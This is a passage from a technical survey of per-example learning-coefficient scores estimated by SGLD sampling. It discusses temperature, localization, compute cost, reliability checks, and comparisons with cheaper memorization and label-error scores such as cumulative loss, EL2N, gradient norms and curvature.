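The temperature is 1/β. When the average loss rises by Δ, the loss term divides the density by e^(nβΔ). At nβ = 20, a rise of 0.05 divides the density by e, about 2.7, and at nβ = 500, a rise of only 0.002 has the same effect. Lowering the temperature therefore restricts the draws to smaller rises in loss. Adam and colleagues liken β to 1/ε, where ε is the tolerance in the volume definition, though an average at one value of β mixes contributions from all tolerances.

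Dividing the estimate λ̂ by nβ gives the average rise in loss over the draws. Urdshals and colleagues report estimates in the hundreds for the Pythia models. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means that the loss rose by about 3.3 per token on average, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token by a factor of 28. Such draws are hard to call low-loss, so anyone who computes per-example scores should report this rise too.

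*Interpreting Complexity* describes temperature in two ways that conflict. It first says that a low temperature confines the draws to a small region around the minimum. Later it says that a hot sampler can damage only mechanisms that matter to few inputs, while a cold one also damages mechanisms that many inputs use. The density supports the first description and contradicts the second. Differentiating the average loss under the localized posterior, with γ held fixed, gives

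dE[Lₙ]/dβ = −n · Var(Lₙ),

which is never positive. Lowering the temperature therefore cannot increase the average damage. For a single example the derivative is −n · Cov(ℓᵢ, Lₙ), so its loss can rise with cooling only if it tends to move against the average.

In the isolated-parameter example, 10,000 examples depend on u and one depends on v. With the pull included, u² averages 1/(20,000β + γ) and v² averages 1/(2β + γ). The table uses γ = 1.

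| β | Average rise, shared parameter u | Average rise, isolated parameter v | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 (hot) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.048 | 0.998 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.83 | 1,670 |
| 10 (cold) | 0.000005 | 0.048 | 9,520 |

At a high temperature, only the pull limits the draws, so both parameters are perturbed equally. As the temperature falls, the perturbations shrink first for the shared parameter and much later for the isolated one. *Interpreting Complexity* found a matching pattern on handwritten digits: the traces of mislabeled and ordinary images looked alike at high temperatures and became distinct as the temperature fell. This result is consistent with the density, but the paper's explanation for it is not.

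The factor β in the mean score can give the opposite impression. In this example, the shared parameter's mean score rises with cooling, from 0.000001 to 0.00005, even though the damage to it falls. Scores from different temperatures are therefore not directly comparable.

An inaccurate sampler could also produce the pattern in the essay's second description. If β rises while η stays fixed, the SGLD variance in a steep direction falls until a = 2/η and then increases, without limit as a approaches 4/η. Directions that many examples depend on tend to be steep, so their variance would start increasing first. A cold run could then damage widely used mechanisms through a sampling error that smaller steps would remove. The essay does not test for this error.

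Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, describe β as a "resolution dial". They break a distribution over token sequences into patterns ordered by size, then bound how much λ̂ changes when the small ones are removed from the data. The bound grows with nβ, so at high temperature (small β) the sampler gives nearly the same estimate with or without the small patterns. The theorem assumes that the model's gradients hardly respond to those patterns and that the pull outweighs the loss curvature throughout the region. It also concerns the whole-model coefficient rather than the per-example one. Still, its implication for a text that occurs once agrees with the table, since at high temperature the loss term does little to keep the sampler away from parameters that predict the text poorly.

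Researchers sample at temperatures far above the theoretically recommended one. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so β = 1/log n would give nβ ≈ 91,000, but Adam and colleagues used nβ = 20. Chen and Murfet say that other values of β make the sampler better behaved, and Urdshals and colleagues report that 1/log n did not give them stable estimates. Unwanted noise may be one reason. By the minibatch formula, it would be about 400σ² times the intended noise at nβ = 91,000 with the other Inception-v1 settings unchanged. Restoring the ratio at nβ = 20 would require a step size about 20 million times smaller.

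Watanabe proved that if β = β₀/log n for any fixed constant β₀, the bias of λ̂ vanishes as n grows. But n is fixed for a single dataset, so any β has this form for some β₀, and the theorem cannot show that a particular choice is good enough.

### Which data to sample on and which to score

The sampler's minibatches and the scored examples can come from different datasets. For Inception-v1, Adam and colleagues ran the sampler on the ImageNet training set and scored 10,000 validation images, which the network had never trained on. Scoring unseen images is suitable for mapping similarities between images, but a test for memorization has to score training examples, ideally with unseen examples for comparison.

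This choice also affects how to interpret the scores. The mean scores add up to λ̂ only if the scored examples are the same ones that define Lₙ. The variance score is linked to an example's own weight only if the example has a term in the density. Both scores can still be computed for an unseen example, but they only measure how its loss responds to perturbations that the other data allow.

At the published temperatures, including an isolated example in the sampler's data barely changes that example's score. For Inception-v1, β is 20 divided by 1.28 million, or about 0.000016. If a direction affects only one image's loss, that loss would need a curvature of about 250 million along it to constrain the draws as strongly as the pull does. So γ effectively determines how far the draws move along such a direction.

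Reweighting the sampler's data changes the distribution too. *Interpreting Complexity* trained a transformer on addition and multiplication and duplicated addition problems in the sampling data to balance the two tasks. The duplication favors draws with lower loss on addition, so it should reduce the addition scores even though the network is unchanged. For language models, the practical choice of sampling data is usually a sample of the training text. Any passage under test should appear in that sample at its natural frequency, or its score will partly reflect how the researcher chose the sample.

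### What it costs

Scoring takes C × T × N forward passes. The sampler also runs a forward and a backward pass on each of C × (b + T) × m examples, and a backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass. Scoring takes most of the compute unless N is small.

*Interpreting Complexity* reports that 1,000 steps with 3,000 handwritten digits took about 30 seconds on a laptop. That is 3 million forward passes through a very small network. Adam and colleagues needed three hours on four A100 GPUs for Inception-v1. Their settings imply 75 million forward passes for scoring, plus sampling work equivalent to about 7 million more.

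Suppose we score 10,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens with a language model that has 7 billion parameters. We use four chains, each with 100 burn-in steps and 100 retained draws, and minibatches of 32 sequences. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 2.9 × 10¹³ per sequence. Scoring every sequence at every retained draw takes 4 million forward passes, or 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations. The sampler also runs forward and backward passes on 25,600 sequences, which adds about 2% to the work. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about 81 hours, which would cost roughly $240 at an assumed price of $3 per hour.

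The published timing for the largest Pythia model suggests a higher figure. Urdshals and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU for one whole-model estimate with four chains of 100 steps. If that time covers all four chains, their code ran the equivalent of about 11,000 forward passes per hour, and the same scoring job would take about 370 hours at that rate. Matching the number of draws in the Inception-v1 run would multiply either figure by nearly 19.

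Memory is also a constraint. At four bytes per parameter, one copy of the model takes 28 gigabytes. Preconditioned SGLD needs the current parameters, the trained parameters, the gradient and the running average of squared gradients, which together take 112 of the H200's 141 gigabytes before counting the network's activations. The loss matrix takes only 16 megabytes. Each forward pass also yields a separate loss for every token, as Kreer and colleagues point out, so a researcher can score just the part of a passage that the model recites. Storing all the per-token losses would take about 33 gigabytes.

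Compute falls almost in proportion to text length, so passages of 100 tokens, enough for a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation, would take about a twentieth as much. Scoring only every tenth draw reduces compute by nearly another factor of ten and loses little information where neighboring draws are almost identical. Even with both changes, the sampled scores take far more compute than a gradient norm, which needs one forward and one backward pass per example.

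## Checking whether the estimates are reliable

No theorem guarantees that SGLD draws from the localized posterior of a neural network, so researchers have to test the estimates. The convergence proofs that Hitchcock and Hoogland surveyed assume limits on how fast the gradient grows with distance, and deep linear networks with two or more layers violate those limits. For example, with a loss of w⁴, one step multiplies w by 1 − 2ηnβw², ignoring the noise and the localizing pull. When w² exceeds 1/(ηnβ), the step overshoots and lands farther from the minimum than it started, and the next step is larger still. A single draw beyond that threshold can therefore make the whole chain diverge.

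### Sampler error

Hitchcock and Hoogland generated deep linear networks at four scales, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. The exact coefficients of these networks are known. They ran a single chain of 50,000 steps for each estimate and kept only the last 5,000. Besides plain SGLD, they tested two adaptive samplers (RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD and a similar version based on the training algorithm Adam) and two samplers that add momentum (SGHMC and SGNHT).

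The measure of accuracy was the relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ. Every sampler's average error was close to zero at some step size, but a significant share of the plain SGLD runs at those step sizes diverged. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their errors varied less from network to network. Their advantage was smaller at 100 million parameters than at 10 million, and it was also less clear at 100,000.

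Hitchcock and Hoogland also counted how many pairs of networks each sampler ordered correctly. The adaptive samplers again did better, and they needed smaller steps to get the order right than to get the values right. This is encouraging for anyone who only wants a ranking, but the networks within each group varied four- to tenfold in width, so many pairs must have had very different coefficients. Two examples from the same dataset may be much harder to order.

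Some samplers fail more visibly than others. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version gave estimates far above d/2, the largest possible value, and the loss along the chain spiked. The Adam version's estimates got worse gradually, with no obvious sign in the losses. In a small language model, where no true value was available, the RMSProp version again failed visibly, while plain SGLD could give plausible but inaccurate estimates.

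The errors also depended on the kind of solution. In networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers overestimated it at typical solutions, which Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain. The momentum samplers seemed best overall at this size. Part of the difference between two networks' estimates may therefore come from a change in the sampler's bias.

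The benchmark only loosely resembles practical use. Its settings give nβ ≈ 72,000, compared with 20 for Inception-v1 and 30 for Pythia. Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of flatness. Their coefficient is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of solutions, which rules out losses like w⁴.

Very small models can fill part of this gap. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds the exact coefficient for any polynomial loss in two parameters. With so few parameters, ordinary numerical integration can also compute every example's mean score and variance score at the chosen β and γ. Comparing the estimates with these scores would test the division among examples, which the deep linear benchmark does not test.

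### Errors that cancel in the total

A sampler can estimate λ̂ correctly but divide it wrongly among the examples. In the earlier case, 10,000 examples depend on u and one depends on v. Suppose the steps are too large for the steep direction u, so its variance is 20% too high, and the run is too short to explore the flat direction v, so its variance is 20% too low. The two errors cancel in the total, which is still correctly 1. But the isolated example's mean score falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and every other example's score is 20% too high.

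Random errors can cancel in the same way. In the earlier model of 10,000 measurements, a draw that moves the parameter by δ changes the loss of measurement i by −rᵢδ + ½δ². The residuals rᵢ sum to zero, so the −rᵢδ terms cancel in the total loss on every draw, but for one measurement the term averages out only over many draws. The table shows the typical error from 100 independent draws at β = 1.

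| Quantity | True value | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Total λ̂ | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Mean score, residual 1 | 0.00005 | 0.001 |
| Mean score, residual 10 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| Variance score, residual 1 | 0.0001 | 0.000014 |
| Variance score, residual 10 | 0.01 | 0.0014 |

The total is accurate to about 14%, but the error in the outlier's mean score is 200 times the score. Shrinking that error to the size of the score would take 4 million independent draws. The variance score is much more reliable because squared deviations cannot cancel.

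The errors in the mean scores also form a pattern that a researcher who ran the sampler only once could easily mistake for a real result. All the measurements share the same draws, so in a single run their mean scores line up almost perfectly with their residuals. If the average δ has the opposite sign in the next run, the ranking reverses.

### Settings that do not transfer

Sampler settings that work for one network can fail on a similar one. *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) estimated the learning coefficient of a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic. The estimate was 116.7 ± 2.2 after a search over a 5 × 5 grid of sampler settings. It was 157 ± 57 for a version with a different activation function, using settings carried over without a new search.

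The two models differ, so the gap between 117 and 157 is not necessarily an error. The growth in uncertainty, to more than a third of the estimate, is a clearer warning. The chains also disagreed. R̂, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, is close to 1 when the chains agree. It was 0.99 after the search but 1.30 with the carried-over settings, above Shirodkar's cutoff of 1.1.

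Even tuning the sampler separately for each checkpoint does not always give reliable estimates. Shirodkar did this for 18 checkpoints trained on one arithmetic task, and seven still gave a negative estimate or an R̂ above 1.1.

Agreement between chains does not prove that an estimate is accurate either. When Shirodkar perturbed only one block of the tuned transformer, the estimate was 147 ± 2, which is higher than the estimate for the whole network, and R̂ was again 0.99. With a quadratic loss and the same β and γ, perturbing some of the parameters cannot give a larger estimate than perturbing all of them. So either the settings differed, the loss was far from quadratic, or at least one estimate was wrong, and one cannot determine which from R̂.

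The sampler failed at the finest scale. When Shirodkar restricted it to a single dead unit, a hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights have both shrunk to about zero, the estimates were negative, and no settings fixed them. This experiment divided the network by parameter rather than by example, but here too a stable estimate for the whole did not guarantee stable estimates for the parts. Computing R̂ from the loss trace of each example of interest, as well as from the average loss, is a sensible precaution.

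### Evaluation noise

Many estimates of λ̂ use the average loss on a random minibatch at each draw, because evaluating the whole dataset takes a lot of compute. The observed loss then varies both because the parameters move and because the minibatch changes. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) introduces the shift-invariant variance estimator (SIVE) to separate these two sources of variation.

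The method starts from a second formula for the coefficient, (nβ)² times the variance of Lₙ(w) over the draws. For a loss of w², both this formula and the one based on the mean give 1/2. The variance of the average loss Lₙ(w) differs from the sum of the variance scores because it includes the covariances between examples. At each draw, Cai evaluates several fresh minibatches without changing the parameters, estimates the noise from the differences among their losses, and subtracts it. Cai proves that the corrected variance is unbiased for the parameters the chain visited, provided that the evaluation minibatches are independent of those that drive the chain.

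In a test on w² with artificial noise, the uncorrected estimate was 6.83 and the corrected one was 0.58. The exact answer for a chain with that step size is 0.55, which differs from 1/2 because of step-size error. The formula in the previous section gives the same result, because at ηa = 0.2 the variance of w is about 5% too large, which makes the variance of w² about 11% too large. Halving the step size would roughly halve this error, so rerunning with smaller steps is a simple way to detect it.

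Cai then followed five small networks as they learned to classify the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. After 40 epochs, or passes through the training data, evaluation noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance estimate. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected estimate fell from 801 to 559, while the corrected one rose from 180 to 228. The same thing happened in all five networks, so the noise was large enough to hide the direction of the trend.

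Per-example scores can avoid this noise. The loss ℓᵢ(w) of a fixed example depends only on the parameters, so evaluating it twice at the same draw gives the same number, apart from rounding. This requires turning off anything random when computing the loss, such as dropout, which disables random units, and augmentation, which randomly crops or distorts the input. Batch normalization should use fixed statistics, since otherwise an example's loss depends on which other examples share its batch. These measures do not remove the minibatch noise in the SGLD steps, and neither does Cai's correction.

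### Checkpoints that are not at a minimum

The estimator assumes that w₀ is a minimum of the training loss. Cai worked out what happens when the loss is instead a pure slope with no curvature. If the loss changes by g·x when the parameters move by x, the density of the localized posterior is proportional to

exp( −nβ g·x − (γ/2) ‖x‖² ).

This distribution is a Gaussian whose center has moved downhill to x = −nβg/γ, with variance 1/γ in every direction. The average change in loss is −nβ‖g‖²/γ, so the usual estimate is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. The variance formula gives the same magnitude with a positive sign. Both estimates depend on γ, and neither reflects any curvature.

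The digit classifiers showed this pattern early in training. After one epoch, the usual estimate averaged −3,161, while the corrected variance estimate was 1,385. The usual estimate did not become positive until about epoch 9. It also depended heavily on the baseline. With the same draws from epoch 1, replacing the loss at w₀ with the lowest loss along the chain changed the estimate to 235, and using the lowest loss around the fully trained network changed it to 4,323.

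For single examples, a leftover slope can distort the ranking of the scores as well as their level. If example i has gradient gᵢ, the slope shifts its mean score by −nβ² gᵢ·g/γ. Scores are too low for examples whose gradients point the same way as the average gradient, and too high for those whose gradients point the opposite way. A mislabeled image could easily be in the second group, since fitting it often conflicts with fitting the other images. Its high mean score would then show only that training was still raising the loss on that image while lowering the average loss. To check whether the result depends on the slope, one could train a copy of the network further at a low learning rate and score the examples again. This check is especially important for language models, which usually stop training well before they reach a minimum.

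### Dependence on the localization strength

Adam and colleagues varied γ for Inception-v1 and compared how similar images were under the resulting loss kernels. At γ = 100, images that were close together under the kernel often had similar colors. As γ increased, color mattered less, and nearby images more often belonged to related categories, such as different kinds of animals. The kernel changed little between γ = 900 and γ = 1,500.

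Part of this change could be sampling error. All the runs used the same step size and number of draws. By the formula in the previous section, a chain at γ = 100 takes 200 steps to lose its dependence on its starting point in a flat direction, compared with 15 steps at γ = 1,300, so the low-γ runs contain far fewer independent draws. But random error alone would not group images by color, so γ probably changes which features of an image the kernel responds to. The sweep measured similarities between images, so it doesn't show how the ranking of single examples depends on γ.

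Cai repeated the measurements at four localization strengths spanning a factor of 64. The direction of the effect was fairly robust, as the corrected variance fell early in training and rose later in 19 of 20 combinations of network and strength. The size of the later rise was not robust and varied from 5.5 to 101.

### Artifacts from the output layer

Adam and colleagues found that ten SGLD steps on an untrained image classifier were enough to recover every image's label from the loss correlations. Because the network was untrained, these correlations could not reflect learned structure. Adam and colleagues traced them to noise in the output layer's weights, which makes the losses of all images with the same label rise and fall together.

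A simplified case shows why. Suppose the noise adds δₖ to the network's output score for each class k. To first order, the loss of an image with label c changes by

−δ_c + Σₖ pₖδₖ,

where pₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k. An untrained network gives every class about the same probability, so this change is nearly identical for all images labeled c and different for images with other labels. To keep the artifact out of their maps, Adam and colleagues prevented images with the same label from counting as neighbors.

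The same formula implies that a single image can have a high variance score simply because the network assigns its recorded label a lower probability. With two classes and independent noise of variance s², the variance of the loss change is 2(1−p)²s², where p is the probability of the recorded label. This is 0.0002s² when p is 0.99 and 0.5s² when p is 0.5, a 2,500-fold difference. Mislabeled images are often harder to fit, so a score could detect them this way without measuring anything about how the network stores them.

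### A checklist

The following checks cover the main errors above. They need no known learning coefficient, so they are possible for any network.

1. Compare rankings between chains and seeds. Split the chains into two groups, compute the scores separately, and check both the rank correlation and the overlap among the highest-scoring examples. Then repeat the comparison on networks trained from different random seeds. Disagreement between chains on one network is a sampling error, but disagreement between networks may be real, because they may have memorized different examples.

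2. Vary β and γ, for example by a factor of three in each direction. The scores should change, but a conclusion about which examples stand out should not depend on one choice. Record the average rise in loss at each setting as well, because draws can move too far from the trained network, as standard draws do on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps, by contrast, should leave the scores about the same.

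3. Score an untrained network with the same architecture, data and labels. It has memorized nothing, so planted wrong labels should not stand out. An untrained network is far from a minimum and many of its mean scores may be negative, so the useful comparison is between planted and ordinary examples, not between the raw scores of the two networks.

4. Compare examples within labels. Rank each image only against others with the same recorded label, of which ImageNet has about 1,300 per class. For text, a similar control compares predictions of the same next token. If the high scores disappear, they came from differences between labels.

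5. Check the correlation with initial loss. Compare the ranking with the one given by ℓᵢ(w₀) alone, then test whether the score still separates memorized from ordinary examples that have similar initial losses. If it does not, a single forward pass per example would have given the same information.

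## Cheaper scores from gradients and second derivatives

With the published Inception-v1 settings, a sampled score takes 7,500 forward passes per image. Researchers have proposed many scores for finding memorized or difficult examples with less compute, and a sampled score is worth the extra compute only if it does better than these. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) notes that such scores lie on different scales, so comparisons have to use rankings rather than raw numbers. The compute figures below count a backward pass as two forward passes.

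### Loss after training

The simplest score is ℓᵢ(w₀), the example's loss under the trained network, which takes one forward pass to compute. A high loss identifies examples that the network still gets wrong, but training lowers the loss on memorized examples too. A network can give probability 0.99 both to a label that follows a general rule and to a wrong label it has memorized, and both examples then have a loss of about 0.01. *The Tail Tells All* (2025) makes this point about membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether an example was in the training data. The most effective attacks train tens to hundreds of extra models, apparently because those models help separate memorized examples from easy ones.

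The loss still provides some information, because networks often fit memorized labels less confidently. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, gave wrong labels to 1% of the images in several datasets and used one minus the network's confidence as a baseline. If confidence means the probability of the recorded label, this baseline ranks examples exactly as the loss does. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random mislabeled image scores higher than a random ordinary one; guessing gives 50%. The baseline reached 99.4% on MNIST, 84.2% on CIFAR-10 and 85.0% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. A score with an AUROC of 95% would therefore beat the baseline on CIFAR-10 but fall short of it on MNIST.

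### Loss accumulated over training

Networks tend to learn easy examples early and memorize others late, so the history of an example's loss can separate examples whose final losses are equal. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, add up the losses:

CSLᵢ = Σₜ ℓᵢ(wₜ),

where wₜ are the parameters at time t. They call this the cumulative sample loss. In practice, one records every example's loss once per epoch and adds up the records at the end. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses the average over epochs instead, which gives the same ranking.

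Training already computes these losses, so storing them takes no extra forward passes. If training uses random crops or dropout, the stored losses are noisy, and a clean measurement takes one extra forward pass per epoch. Ravikumar and colleagues illustrate the score with ImageNet photographs of peacocks. The loss drops quickly and stays low for an easy photograph but stays high for much longer for a hard one. They prefer the sum to the time at which the loss first crosses a threshold, because the loss may fall below the threshold in one epoch and rise above it in the next.

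They also prove, under assumptions about the training algorithm, that a group's average cumulative loss limits its average memorization score. However, a high cumulative loss does not imply a high memorization score. An example the network never learns has a very high cumulative loss, but its memorization score is about zero because the network gets it wrong with or without training on it.

The main experimental evidence is a high cosine similarity between the cumulative loss and Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores. Cosine similarity is a weak test here because it does not subtract the averages. Two long lists of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, even though they are uncorrelated. The results on practical tasks are more convincing. Ravikumar and colleagues report state-of-the-art detection of mislabeled and duplicated images.

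*Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) scores an example by the spread between the 25th and 75th percentiles of its loss over training. Among the 1% of CIFAR-10 images with the largest spread, a leading membership inference attack could confidently identify 61% as training data. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) instead uses the point in training after which the network always classifies the example correctly, and finds only a moderate correlation with the memorization score.

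All of these scores need the training history, which is often unavailable for a released model. They also depend on the training run, so two runs that ended at exactly the same parameters could give an example different cumulative losses, whereas the example's learning coefficient would be the same.

### Gradient norm and error norm

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, wanted to find examples that they could remove from a training set without lowering test accuracy. They proposed two scores. The gradient norm score, GraNd, is the expected length of an example's loss gradient at a chosen time in training:

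GraNdᵢ = E ‖∇ℓᵢ(wₜ)‖.

The expectation is over training runs with different random seeds. It was estimated by training ten networks and averaging the length of each example's gradient across them. Besides the training, this takes as much compute as 30 forward passes per example, three for each network. An ordinary backward pass returns only the summed gradient of a batch, so the code must keep each example's gradient separate.

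The length of an example's gradient limits how much that example can affect others in a single training step, which is the reason for using it as a score. If a step uses the gradients of a set of examples, leaving out example i changes how fast the loss on another example j falls. The change is η ∇ℓⱼ · ∇ℓᵢ, where η is the learning rate, and its size is at most η ‖∇ℓⱼ‖ ‖∇ℓᵢ‖. An example with a short gradient therefore has little effect on any other example in that step. An example with a long gradient may also have little effect, because its gradient can be perpendicular to the others or cancel against them.

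The error norm score, EL2N, replaces the gradient with the error in the output probabilities:

EL2Nᵢ = E ‖p − e‖,

where p is the vector of probabilities that the network gives to the classes, and e has a 1 for the recorded label and 0 elsewhere. The loss gradient equals Σₖ (pₖ − eₖ) ∇fₖ, where fₖ is the network's raw output for class k. If the vectors ∇fₖ are perpendicular and have equal lengths for all classes and examples, the two scores are proportional. EL2N needs no backward pass, so it costs ten forward passes with ten networks.

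For a single network, EL2N adds little information to the loss. With two classes it equals √2(1 − p), where p is now the probability of the recorded label, so it ranks examples exactly as the loss does. With ten classes, it lies between 1.05(1 − p) and 1.41(1 − p). Any advantage over the final loss must come mostly from measuring early in training and averaging over networks. Paul and colleagues found that scores from a single network worked less well than averaged scores.

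They used EL2N scores from early in training to remove half of CIFAR-10, which slightly improved test accuracy. The examples with the highest scores were often mislabeled, unrepresentative or photographed at odd angles. When they kept only 40% of the data, the best subset excluded about 500 of the highest-scoring examples, and more after they randomized 10% of the labels. They found no correlation between either GraNd or EL2N and memorization scores on CIFAR-100. GraNd and EL2N seem to measure how hard an example is to learn, not whether the network memorizes it.

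The 2021 paper also originally reported that GraNd worked on untrained networks. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, could not replicate this. On CIFAR-10, the scores from untrained networks closely followed the length of the input vector, ‖x‖, and selecting data by either quantity was no better than selecting it at random. A classifier with one linear layer shows why the scores follow input length. Its gradient norm is ‖p − e‖ · ‖x‖, and before training it gives all classes about the same probability, so only ‖x‖ differs much between examples.

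Kirsch traced the original result to a bug in a software library. The code treated zero as a missing value, so a request for the checkpoint at step 0 returned the latest checkpoint, and the supposedly untrained networks had been trained. Paul and colleagues have since corrected the paper. Kirsch's experiments did reproduce the results for GraNd and EL2N scores from epoch 20.

### Curvature in the parameters

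An example's loss has a Hessian Hᵢ with respect to the parameters. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, adds up the curvature along every parameter. Computing the diagonal directly is impractical for a large network, but Hutchinson's estimator approximates the trace without it. It draws a random vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, computes vᵀHᵢv, and averages the result over several vectors. This average equals the trace in expectation because vⱼ² is always 1, while vⱼvₖ averages to zero when j and k differ.

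For example, take a model with two parameters and the Hessian

H = [[2, 1], [1, 3]].

The vector (1, 1) gives 2 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 7, and (1, −1) gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 3 = 3. The other two possible vectors give the same two values, so the average is 5, which is the trace. A single draw is off by 2 because of the off-diagonal entries, and averaging 100 independent draws reduces the typical error to 0.2.

The product vᵀHᵢv also does not require the Hessian itself. For a small step h, it is approximately

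[ ℓᵢ(w₀ + hv) − 2ℓᵢ(w₀) + ℓᵢ(w₀ − hv) ] / h².

The procedure for a whole dataset is then:

1. Record every example's loss at w₀.
2. Draw v, move the parameters to w₀ + hv and then to w₀ − hv, and record every loss at both points.
3. Apply the formula to each example.
4. Repeat with new vectors and average the results for each example.

Ten vectors take 21 forward passes per example. The step size h matters because rounding error hides the differences if h is too small, and the quadratic approximation fails if h is too large. In a network with 11 million parameters, even h = 0.001 moves the parameters a distance of 3.3.

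The Fisher trace comes from an example's contribution Fᵢ to the Fisher information. The trace of a vector's outer product with itself is its squared length, so

tr Fᵢ = Σₖ pₖ ‖∇ log pₖ(xᵢ)‖².

This trace is the average squared gradient norm over labels drawn from the network's own probabilities, so it doesn't need the recorded label. With ten classes, the exact sum takes one forward pass and ten backward passes, which is also the compute of 21 forward passes. A language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens, so labels have to be sampled instead. The estimate can be noisy when the network is confident, because rare labels have much larger gradients. In the two-class model below, if the network gives one class a probability of 0.99, the other class supplies 99% of the trace but comes up in only 1% of the samples.

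The two traces are closely related. For the usual classification loss,

Hᵢ = Fᵢ + Σₖ (pₖ − eₖ) ∇²fₖ.

The last term shrinks to zero as the network's probability for the recorded label approaches 1, and it is always zero in a linear model. The table compares the scores for a linear model with two classes, one weight vector and an input of length 1.

| Probability of recorded label | Loss | Error norm | Gradient norm | Hessian and Fisher traces |
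|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1.40 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

The traces are highest when the model is uncertain and equally low when it is confident, whether it is right or wrong. In a deep network the Hessian trace can also depend on the label, but the Fisher trace cannot, so it detects a wrong label only if training on that label changed the network near the example.

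Both traces also omit how the other examples constrain the parameters. In the isolated-parameter example, where 10,000 examples have loss u² and one has loss v², every example has a Hessian trace of 2, but the mean scores differ by a factor of 10,000. Positive and negative curvature can also cancel in the Hessian trace, which is zero for w₁² − w₂². The most direct evidence that parameter curvature helps to find atypical examples comes from a score, described below, that compares two trained networks.

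### Curvature in the input

Input-loss curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the input changes, with the parameters held fixed. In the linear model above, the parameter Hessian is p(1 − p)xxᵀ, while the input Hessian is p(1 − p)wwᵀ. The first depends on the length of the input and the second on the length of the weights. Rescaling a hidden unit's weights without changing the network's function can alter the parameter curvature but not the input curvature.

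Garg and colleagues proposed input-loss curvature as a measure of memorization in 2023. They applied Hutchinson's method to the square of the input Hessian, whose trace is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, so positive and negative curvature cannot cancel. For an image x, they computed

(1/m) Σᵥ ‖ ∇ₓℓ(x + hv) − ∇ₓℓ(x) ‖²,

with m = 10 random vectors v that change every pixel by ±h, and h = 0.001. They repeated this during training and averaged the results. Each checkpoint requires 11 gradients per image, or 33 forward passes.

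The result had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. Among the most memorized images, the similarity rose to 0.90 and 0.87. If the memorization scores in this group are nearly equal, any positive score that varies little will have a high cosine similarity with them, so the rise may not mean much. Garg and colleagues also chose h by comparing the scores it produced with the same memorization scores, so the test was not fully independent.

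Their planted-label test provides better evidence. The table gives the AUROC for input-loss curvature, the confidence baseline, and Confident Learning, which finds label errors through cross-validation.

| Data and share of wrong labels | Confidence baseline | Confident Learning | Input-loss curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 84.2% | 92.4% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 81.5% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
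| CIFAR-100, 1% | 85.0% | 83.1% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 83.4% | 84.6% | 84.3% |

Curvature did clearly better when wrong labels were rare, but most of its advantage disappeared when 10% of labels were wrong. It also found errors that the memorization scores had missed. When Garg and colleagues trained without weight decay, which penalizes large weights, 45 of the 100 ImageNet images with the highest curvature belonged to pairs of duplicates with conflicting labels.

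Averaging over training matters because curvature falls in later epochs. On CIFAR-100, the average curvature of the training images rose until the network began to overfit, at around epoch 20, and then declined. By then the network already classified most images correctly, and further training mainly increased its confidence. When the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, small changes to the input barely affect the loss. A single measurement on the final network can therefore miss examples that had high curvature earlier.

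Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024) looked for a theoretical explanation in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, and proved that an example's memorization score is at most a multiple of its input-loss curvature plus a constant. The curvature here is that of networks trained without the example. The constant contains terms for the training algorithm's stability, generalization error and bias, multiplied by numbers that grow with the dataset. For 50,000 images, the multiplier on the generalization term is about 200,000. Since a memorization score cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only if these terms are extremely small.

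They tested the predicted relationship with 1,000 CIFAR-100 networks and 100 ImageNet networks. They sorted the images into 50 bins by memorization score, then plotted each bin's average score against its highest curvature. The trend was close to linear, except at the ends of the range. But a plot of 50 bins does not show how well curvature ranks individual images, because images in the same bin may have very different curvatures.

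In *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues describe a newer score that avoids second derivatives. It accumulates the gradient of the loss with respect to the input over training. They report that it correlates highly with memorization scores and uses about 1/140 of the compute needed for input-loss curvature and a tenth of that needed for cumulative loss. Part of the reduction comes from stopping training when the norm of the weights peaks.

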